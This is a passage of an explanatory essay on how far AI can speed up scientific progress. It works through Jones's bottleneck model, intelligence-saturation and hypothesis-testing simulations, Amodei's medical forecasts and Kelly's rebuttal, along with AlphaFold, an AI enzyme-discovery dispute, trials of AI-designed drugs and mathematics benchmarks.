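Here *g* is the growth rate of whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart condition, and *D* is their budget. The share of tasks that machines do is γ. *M* is the machines' average productivity at those tasks and μ is the price of a unit of machinery, so μ/*M* is the cost of one unit of machine work. *H* is the researchers' productivity and *w* is their wage, so *w*/*H* is the cost of one unit of human work. The exponent *b* equals θ/(θ − 1). *A* collects everything that better machines leave unchanged at first, including how hard the field is to advance. When θ is −1, *b* is one half and the formula becomes simpler:

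g = A × D / [γ√(μ/M) + (1 − γ)√(w/H)]²

Machine productivity appears only in the ratio μ/*M*, so making a machine ten times cheaper speeds up research exactly as much as making it ten times more productive. Machine intelligence in Jones's sense therefore includes cheap cognitive labour as well as better reasoning.

According to the formula, if machines account for a third of research spending, making them 1% more productive raises the rate of progress by a third of 1%. This marginal return to machine intelligence shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

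### Four worked examples

Pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones usually assumes that one third goes to machines. An imaginary project illustrates the case where θ is −1. It takes 12 months and costs $12 million. The human tasks take eight months and cost $8 million, and the machine tasks take four months and cost $4 million.

Suppose the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Those tasks then take no time and cost nothing, which leaves eight months of human work. If the laboratory spends the $4 million it saves on hiring 50% more researchers, the larger staff finishes that work in 5⅓ months. The research used to take 12 months, so it now goes 2.25 times as fast.

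Much of the non-pay spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, ten months of work remain, and the savings pay for 1.2 times as much of everything else. Research is then only 1.44 times as fast, even if the AI is infinitely capable.

The results are much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the limits for infinitely productive machines.

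| Tasks that now take no time | Months of work left | Spending on each remaining task | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 10 | 1.2 times | 8.3 months | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 8 | 1.5 times | 5.3 months | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 6 | 2 times | 3 months | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 0.8 | 15 times | 1.6 days | 225 times |

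The bottom row is based on the generous assumption that 15 times as many researchers could do the remaining 0.8 months of human work, about 24 days, in less than two days. Real teams rarely divide up work so well. If the extra people made no difference, the project would take the full 24 days and go 15 times as fast as before. The laboratory could instead run 15 such projects side by side, but the field would advance 225 times as fast only if the projects didn't depend on one another's results.

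### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

If machines become ten times as productive at the tasks they already do, the formula gives a research speed-up of about 1.7 times. If they become a hundred times as productive, the speed-up is about 2.0 times, and no further improvement at those tasks can raise it above 2.25. Most of the remaining time is spent on tasks the machines don't do, so making them even smarter would speed up research very little.

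Automating more tasks can speed up the ones that hold research back. In another of Jones's examples, machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the total cost, which implies that they do four times as much work per dollar as people. If machines no better than these took over every task, research would also go 2.25 times as fast, the same gain as from machines that were infinitely good at half the tasks. This gain depends on the machines' cost advantage, so if they did only about as much work per dollar as people, automating more tasks would gain nothing.

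Jones also calculates that research cannot speed up tenfold until AI does about half of the tasks that people do now, however good it is at the tasks it does. If AI does 60% of them, machines have to become about a hundred times as productive, and if it does 80%, ten times is enough. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems as able as the best human experts. In this model, even such a country could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the human work had to happen away from a computer.

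In his talk, Jones compares research to a corridor of closed doors, where most open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. DeepMind's AI system GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known, which Jones describes as labeling many doors at once. Somebody still has to make each material, measure it and find a use for it, so a creative idea is often only the start of the research.

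Intelligence still matters, because a smarter system can usually do more kinds of task. Jones sets the machines' productivity and their share of tasks separately, but a more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), links them. In its model, progress in AI gets more research out of each unit of computing and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the second effect is strong, better reasoning lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, which matters a great deal for the speed of research. However, the model covers only how AI thinking replaces human thinking in AI research, and it leaves out the possibility that experiments become the limit.

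*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which runaway growth is possible even though bottlenecks remain, if machines take over tasks fast enough. The outcome in these models depends crucially on whether the list of tasks that only people or slow equipment can do keeps shrinking or stops shrinking with some tasks left.

### After the first surge

All the multiples above describe the first effect of better AI. Later effects depend on how past progress affects further research. Researchers may use up the easy discoveries, an effect economists call "fishing out", or each discovery may lead to others.

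Jones represents this with another parameter, φ (phi). Each further gain takes more effort than the last if φ is below 0, and less if it is above 0. For the many outcomes that normally grow by a percentage each year, such as income per person, the threshold is 1. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the outcome improves, unless research spending rises to compensate. He cites evidence that φ is below 1 for the economy as a whole and for computer chips, so he expects the first effect of a surge in AI to be larger than the later ones.

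For example, suppose φ is 0, so that every gain of the same absolute size takes the same effort, and suppose AI makes research 2.25 times as fast. If the budget and the machines then stay the same, growth will return to its old percentage rate once the outcome reaches 2.25 times its starting level. People would still be better off, because they would have reached that level sooner than without the AI. But a single jump in machine capability would not raise the growth rate permanently. That would take AI that kept improving or taking over more tasks.

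### Thinking and physical work

A second model comes from Kording and Marinescu's 2025 Brookings Institution paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide production into an intelligence part, which people or computers can do remotely, and a physical part, which needs bodies, machines or presence. They apply the model to an economy, but the same reasoning fits a laboratory.

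*Intelligence saturation*, Kording's plain-language version of the argument, gives the example of a baseball player. Predicting where the ball will go takes impressive computation, and a better brain would do it better. But even an infinitely good brain would miss some balls, because arms and muscles move only so fast. More intelligence helps less and less as the player approaches the body's limits.

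The paper expresses this in one formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is total output, *P* is the physical input and *I* is the intelligence input. The weight τ (tau) sets how much the physical input matters. The parameter ρ (rho) corresponds to Jones's θ. The two inputs are complements when ρ is below 0 and substitutes when it is above 0. If *P* stays fixed while *I* grows, output approaches a ceiling when the inputs are complements but grows without limit when they are substitutes.

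Kording and Marinescu set ρ at about −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. At that elasticity, if the price of one input rises 10% relative to the other, its relative use falls by only about 6%. Jones's usual value of θ corresponds to a slightly lower elasticity, 0.5.

Complementarity guarantees that returns to intelligence eventually run out, but the ceiling on output may be far above present levels. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and the physical part has a weight of 0.2, as in the paper's main case. Infinite intelligence would then raise output to about 11 if ρ is −0.67, to 5 if ρ is −1, and to almost 10 million if ρ is −0.1. Kording and Marinescu try all three values in their simulations, and all three make the inputs complements.

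The ceiling also assumes that physical capacity stays fixed or grows slowly. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by noting that the price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months, while the capital that American businesses use, such as machinery and buildings, grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. A reader of Kording's article objected that the main limit on robots may be the software that controls them. If so, smarter AI would soon produce far more capable robots, and physical capacity would grow along with intelligence.

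### Agents that choose better tests

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. The agents differ only in how well they choose what to test next.

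An agent's intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, and a perfect chooser, or oracle, has a β of 1. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to an advance, an agent picks one of those with probability β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one hypothesis in twenty is good. The ordinary agent then chooses well 14.5% of the time and the oracle always does, so the oracle makes advances about seven times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, lucky guesses help the ordinary agent less, and the oracle's advantage approaches ten, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, but can't exceed it however hard the problem is.

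Luuk ran the simulation in a digital setting, where each test took 1 unit of time, and in a physical setting, where each took 100. The oracle needed an average of 9.4 units to make every discovery available to it in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. The ordinary agent needed about 90 units in the digital setting, about a tenth of the time the oracle needed in the physical setting. Nearly all of the gap comes from the length of the tests, although the physical problems were also somewhat harder because the value of each hypothesis depended on more of the others.

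A smarter agent wastes fewer tests, but it still has to run the necessary ones. In the simulation's physical setting, the oracle ran about nine tests and wasted almost none, so better choices could not have saved much more time.

The tenfold limit follows from giving the ordinary agent a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.01, the limit would be a hundredfold. Nobody has measured the β of a working scientist, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would be than people.

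### Could a smarter researcher shorten the tests?

In the simulation, a test takes the same time no matter who designs it. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption and lists several ways it could fail. A superintelligence might design a laboratory test that checks many hypotheses at once, or find something quicker to measure that predicts the result. It might develop a theory good enough to answer the question by deduction. It might also build an instrument that shows directly what researchers now have to infer.

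He answers that a new method is itself a hypothesis, so someone has to build it and check it against known results at the old speed. He accepts that later tests could go much faster, but his simulation leaves out this speedup.

The oracle's nine physical tests take about 900 units. If it first spends 300 units developing an instrument that cuts each test from 100 units to 10, the whole job takes about 390. In a programme of 90 tests, the same instrument would reduce the total from 9,000 units to 1,200. Methods like this save the most time in long programmes with many similar tests, which are also where slow testing does the most harm.

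How much we can speed up a test depends on why it is slow. Better equipment can shorten a measurement that takes months because the present equipment is crude. It can do much less when the process under study is slow, as in a trial of whether a drug prevents a disease that takes ten years to appear. A simulation could replace some of these tests, but only after someone has checked it against enough real results to trust it. Running many tests at once also helps, unless each one depends on the result of the last.

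Jones's model similarly assumes a fixed list of research tasks, though a clever redesign might make some of them unnecessary. In the formula, removing a quarter of the human tasks has the same effect as giving them to an infinitely capable machine, so the model can account for a redesign once somebody knows what share of the tasks it removes. The model cannot predict whether a smarter researcher would find such a redesign.

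New tools can also lengthen the list. Jones discusses the economist Bronwyn Hall's comments on the paper. Hall points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still did a large share of the work. One reason is that new instruments create new jobs for people.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value of θ matters as much as the list of tasks. If a third of spending goes to machines and they become infinitely productive at their current tasks, research becomes 2.25 times as fast when θ is −1, about 3.4 times as fast when θ is −0.5, and about 86 times as fast when θ is −0.1. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, it becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

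The best support for −1 comes from a 2019 study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the parameter separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that it appeared to be below 0 in every field, with a median of about −1. This evidence is broad, but it comes from differences between researchers, not from changes in what machines could do, and a weak colleague may hold back a team more or less than a slow experiment does.

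He also cites Amdahl's law from computer science, which calculates the speed of a whole system as a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This corresponds to θ = −1. That formula fits research well when each stage must wait for the one before it, and less well when stages overlap or one can make up for another.

His third argument comes from experience. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a single large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. He says the same of telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold, each of which vastly improved one part of a larger task. These cases are strong evidence against a θ near 1, under which such improvements should have made progress explode. They are much weaker evidence for −1 in particular, because the gains would also have been modest at −0.5 and nobody has a precise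 measure of how fast economics advances.

Kording and Marinescu have less evidence for their parameter. They say no one has measured it directly, so they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, because they see labour as more like thinking and capital as more like physical work. They also cite research productivity, which has fallen by 8–10% a year across the fields economists have studied, even as researchers gained far more computing power. Productivity would be expected to fall if thinking had run into physical limits, but it would also fall if the easy discoveries were running out, even in a field where thinking could replace experiments.

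The most direct attempt to measure how easily computing can replace researchers concerns AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing can easily replace researchers, these firms should have responded by using much more computing per researcher.

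Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes. Their second took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and it gave −0.10. Computing became cheaper, but each experiment near the frontier needed so much more of it that the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

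Only one of these results can be right, and the data can't settle which. The study has 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to use a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that every firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They caution that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much. They also say researchers might need fewer experiments if they chose them more carefully or tried ideas at small scale first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labour, the computing that runs AI systems, the computing that trains them, and data could each limit AI progress, depending on how easily one can replace another.

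Jones proposes measuring θ by experiment, one field at a time. Researchers would divide a project into tasks, vary the quality of the work on some of them, and measure how much the final result changed. Part of the preparation already exists for machine learning. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate published research, breaks 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. It also records how long people and AI systems took. A similar list for a laboratory science would have to include the hours or months that each experiment runs unattended.

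## Medicine: a century of progress in ten years?

Medicine depends on some of the slowest experiments in science, because it takes months or years to learn whether a treatment helped patients. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* nevertheless predicts that "powerful AI" would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

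Amodei counts the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, order materials, instruct people and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. In the years that follow, he thinks, doctors could learn to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan could double. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make this list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

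### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. One is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers developed from a bacterial defence system. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people keep making them, often in small projects that nobody else thought promising. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

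He also argues that people could have made many of them years earlier. He says biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. The history supports a weaker claim. Researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they didn't work out that the repeats belong to an immune system until the mid-2000s. They did so partly by comparing the DNA between the repeats with viral DNA, much of which other laboratories had sequenced since 1987. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have saved several years at the end, but much of the evidence did not exist in 1987.

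Amodei assumes that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, so that making those discoveries ten times as fast makes overall progress ten times as fast. Without that assumption, the speedup could be smaller. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast if the two halves add up, but only 1.8 times as fast if each half has to wait for the other.

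He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Although both would mean going at least a hundred times as fast, a decade leaves time for chains of experiments in which each depends on the last. More copies of the AI can run more chains side by side, but they can't finish a ten-year chain in one year.

### Five limits and the ways round them

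Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and some human studies take decades. Another is a lack of data, which in biology usually means a lack of clear data. When Amodei measured proteins as a researcher, for example, his results didn't show which type of cell each protein had come from. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could not predict them much better than people do. The last two limits are human society, since many things are impossible "without breaking laws, harming humans, or messing up society", and physical law.

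Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits over time, though not physical law. AI might develop a test on cells that replaces an animal experiment, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help redesign the clinical trial system. Slow experiments and scarce data would hold back nearly everything at first, then gradually matter less. This requires AI to do much more than analyse data that people have collected. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new methods. In Jones's terms, Amodei is assuming that AI will take over most of the tasks in the field.

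Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought the forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* too cautious. One objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop improving once it is a little better than the best humans. Another doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way round the bottlenecks. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he wrote that AI would probably go on improving itself, but with a smaller effect than people imagine because things other than intelligence would limit the pace of progress. Unknown ways round a bottleneck may exist, as the commenters say, but nobody can say how long it would take to find one, so the possibility doesn't support a particular date.

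*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay about the dangers of AI, repeats his definition of powerful AI. It says that this level of AI, which he hopes will defeat disease, is also the level that "raises civilizational concerns" for him.

### Kelly's objection and the reply to it

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of sudden scientific transformation in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He used the title as a name for the belief that anyone can solve any problem by thinking about it cleverly enough. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

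Kelly argued that even a superintelligence could not learn how cells age by reading everything published about the body, because most of the necessary data don't exist yet. Those data have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would also learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which would still grow and age at their usual pace.

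He accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. Amodei acknowledges that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". They disagree about how much of the delay is unavoidable.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long blog post answering Kelly, proposes four ways to shorten it. A superintelligence could run experiments faster, get more information from each one, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. The post describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once, using tiny amounts of each compound. It also points out that people sometimes have everything they need for an invention and still miss it. Ancient civilisations had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first well-documented flight with people aboard was in 1783.

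As in Luuk's simulation, better choices save time only by reducing the number of wasted experiments. Running tests in parallel doesn't make any one result arrive sooner either. If a change in a cell takes ten years to appear, researchers testing 1,536 dishes of cells at once will still wait ten years to see it. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, but offers no evidence for that ratio. It also proposes building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, so that experiments take less time. Researchers would have to check the networks against real cells, as Kelly said of simulations, and the post accepts that physical tests would still be necessary.

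The strongest point in the reply is that it might be possible to extend life by repairing damage faster than it builds up, without the full understanding of how cells age that Kelly assumed was necessary. Medicine has often advanced without such understanding. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796 without knowing what a virus was, although he still had to try it on people.

*Think Twice* makes its weakest argument about speed of thought, imagining minds that run ten million times as fast as ours. Such a mind could do ten million years' worth of thinking during a one-year trial, but it would still have to wait a year for the result.

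Kelly's claims that thought alone won't cure ageing and that nothing much would happen the next day therefore still hold. His advice to "relax" is harder to defend, because a century of medical progress in ten years would be far faster than anything in history, even with a great deal of waiting for experiments.

### What AlphaFold solved

The best example of AI replacing slow experiments is DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei calls AlphaFold a "proof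 of principle" for his forecast, though he notes that both the tool and the problem it solves are narrow.

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can make some experiments unnecessary, as well as analyse biological data. But a protein's shape is only one of the things a drug developer needs to know. Many proteins change shape as they work, and some have no fixed shape. A predicted structure also doesn't show which protein is responsible for a disease, whether blocking it would help a patient, or what else in the body the drug would affect.

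*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* makes a similar point about rentosertib, a lung drug that AI helped design. It argues that structure prediction and laboratory chemistry can be enough when the target protein spends most of its time in one shape that a drug can bind to. Proteins that keep changing shape are harder targets.

Kelly's post quoted a scenario, much like Yudkowsky's plan for molecular machines, in which a superintelligence starts by solving protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem for natural proteins. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, so the scenario remains untested, but its success shows how much work can remain after a famous problem is solved.

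### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that looked like the discoveries Amodei had in mind. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes work by a biology group the company formed that spring. The group's biologists asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

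Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising in 21 hours. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, much as researchers once noticed CRISPR's repeats. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and that its own scientists gave "only high-level direction".

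Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same viral sequences and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in his research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

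If Claude had learned about the pattern from those conversations, the announcement would be little evidence of its ability to discover things. If it found the pattern independently, it matched a specialist's unpublished finding in less than a day. Determining which happened would require a record of everything the model had seen before the search began.

Even by Anthropic's account, only the search was fast. The company's researchers still need laboratory work to find out what the enzyme system does, and they have not published their findings in a peer-reviewed journal. Amodei wrote that they suspect it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing or explain what is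 happening.

### Novices in the laboratory

Good advice from AI may not lead to good results in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help 153 people with little laboratory experience acquire the skills for making a virus. Those skills would be useful to medicine and also to someone planning an attack.

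The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks, with goals but no instructions. They had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless kind of virus and measure RNA. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many participants would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

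Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) managed it. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success.

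One reason for the disappointing result is that the models made mistakes. In DNA assembly, AI users placed their first orders sooner but did not get them right more often, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a pipette, which is hard to explain in text.

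AI did far more for beginners who worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't directly compare the gains, but they fit the idea that AI helps less as the work becomes more physical. They don't show what experts could do with AI, and AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025. A virtual biologist that directed trained staff and robots would also avoid much of the clumsiness that held these beginners back.

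### The record of AI-designed drugs

A drug that works in the laboratory still has to go through trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a larger group, usually for longer.

Rentosertib has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal lung-scarring disease that existing drugs can slow but not reverse. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a possible target, and other software designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence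 Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the drug's first results in patients, after a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, so each group had only about 18 people.

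The researchers measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports an average gain of 98.4 ml at the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). The placebo group lost an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml). The difference is about 119 ml, which would matter to patients if it is real. But combining the two intervals puts the difference roughly between −10 and 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

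A larger trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that the first of a planned 320 patients received a dose in September 2026. Patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the study, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as the entire AI-assisted discovery stage.

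Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. If that is right, no such drug had completed the usual route to approval by then. Others have failed before approval. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 did not relieve symptoms in a phase 2 trial in 2023. In 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Longer follow-up could also fail to confirm rentosertib's 12-week result.

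*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 80–90% of the time, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2 they had passed about 40% of the time, close to the usual rate, though few drugs had got that far. So AI seemed to be producing drugs safe enough to continue, but not yet choosing targets that worked much more often than usual.

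### Faster ideas or better candidates?

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials. If AI made discovery instant, the programme would take six years, so the drug would arrive only about 1.67 times as fast. As in Jones's model, a still smarter AI could not improve on this.

Most candidates fail, however, and a smarter designer could also reduce the failures. Suppose hospitals can start testing 100 new candidates a year and one in ten succeeds. Raising the success rate to one in five would increase the number of approved drugs from 10 a year to 20. Instant discovery at the same success rate would bring each drug to patients four years sooner, but the number would stay at 10 a year because hospitals couldn't test more candidates.

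How much work this saves depends on the phase in which drugs stop failing. The table uses rounded pass rates close to the industry's averages (50% in phase 1, 30% in phase 2 and 60% in phase 3) and assumes that regulators approve every drug that passes all three.

| Pass rates | Phase 1 trials per approved drug | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 60% | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
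| Phase 1 rises to 85% | 6.5 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Phase 2 rises to 60% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Raising the phase 1 success rate to 85%, roughly what Jayatunga and colleagues found, reduces only the number of phase 1 trials needed, and these are usually the smallest and cheapest. Doubling the phase 2 success rate halves the number of trials needed in both phases. To do that, AI would have to get better at predicting which proteins matter in human disease, which researchers learn largely from human data.

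More effective drugs can also be tested in smaller trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients, or 80 instead of 320. However, a trial of 80 people would probably not reveal a side effect that harms one person in a thousand.

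Regulators also move faster when a drug works very well. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken about two. He thinks his forecast leaves time for a few attempts at each problem, with trials taking about a year and many running in parallel. But the vaccine trials went quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. Each patient testing rentosertib will have to take it for a year, however well it works.

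Ageing is the hardest case, because the outcome may take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell experiments, or simulations, will give researchers quicker answers. "Biological clocks", which estimate a person's age from measurements of the body, are another possible shortcut. Insilico says that six such clocks showed a lower biological age after patients took rentosertib. But improving a measurement does not always help the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that some of those drugs increased deaths. Before relying on biological clocks, researchers would have to show that treatments that lower biological age also help people live longer.

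## Mathematics and software: what happens when thinking is nearly the whole job

Mathematicians can find out whether a proof is correct by checking it, while researchers testing whether a treatment slows ageing may have to wait decades for the answer. Mathematics needs no patients or cell cultures, and a programmer can write and run new software at one desk. If greater intelligence reliably produces beneficial technology anywhere, it should do so in these two fields. Jones expects fields that consist almost entirely of thinking to gain the most from AI.

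Quick checks also make an AI system easier to train. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how models in mathematics and coding generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Training in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. AI has become strong in mathematics and coding partly because answers there are easy to check, so its record in these fields probably overstates what it can do elsewhere.

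### How a computer checks a proof

Much of the machine checking in 2026 used Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, however long the proof is. The kernel can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have rewritten it in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Many projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

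Software has weaker checks than mathematics. A compiler checks that code follows the rules of its language, and tests check that it gives the right output for chosen inputs. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought of, or do something that no user wants.

### From 5% to 97.6%, and two out of 68

The steepest rise came on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved.

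The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model scoring 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. Epoch also gave Astra 68 unsolved problems from the long list that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Working within a fixed budget, Astra solved two, or about 3%. A larger budget might have raised that figure, but the result suggests that near-perfect scores on solved problems are a poor guide to performance on unsolved ones.

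### Famous problems

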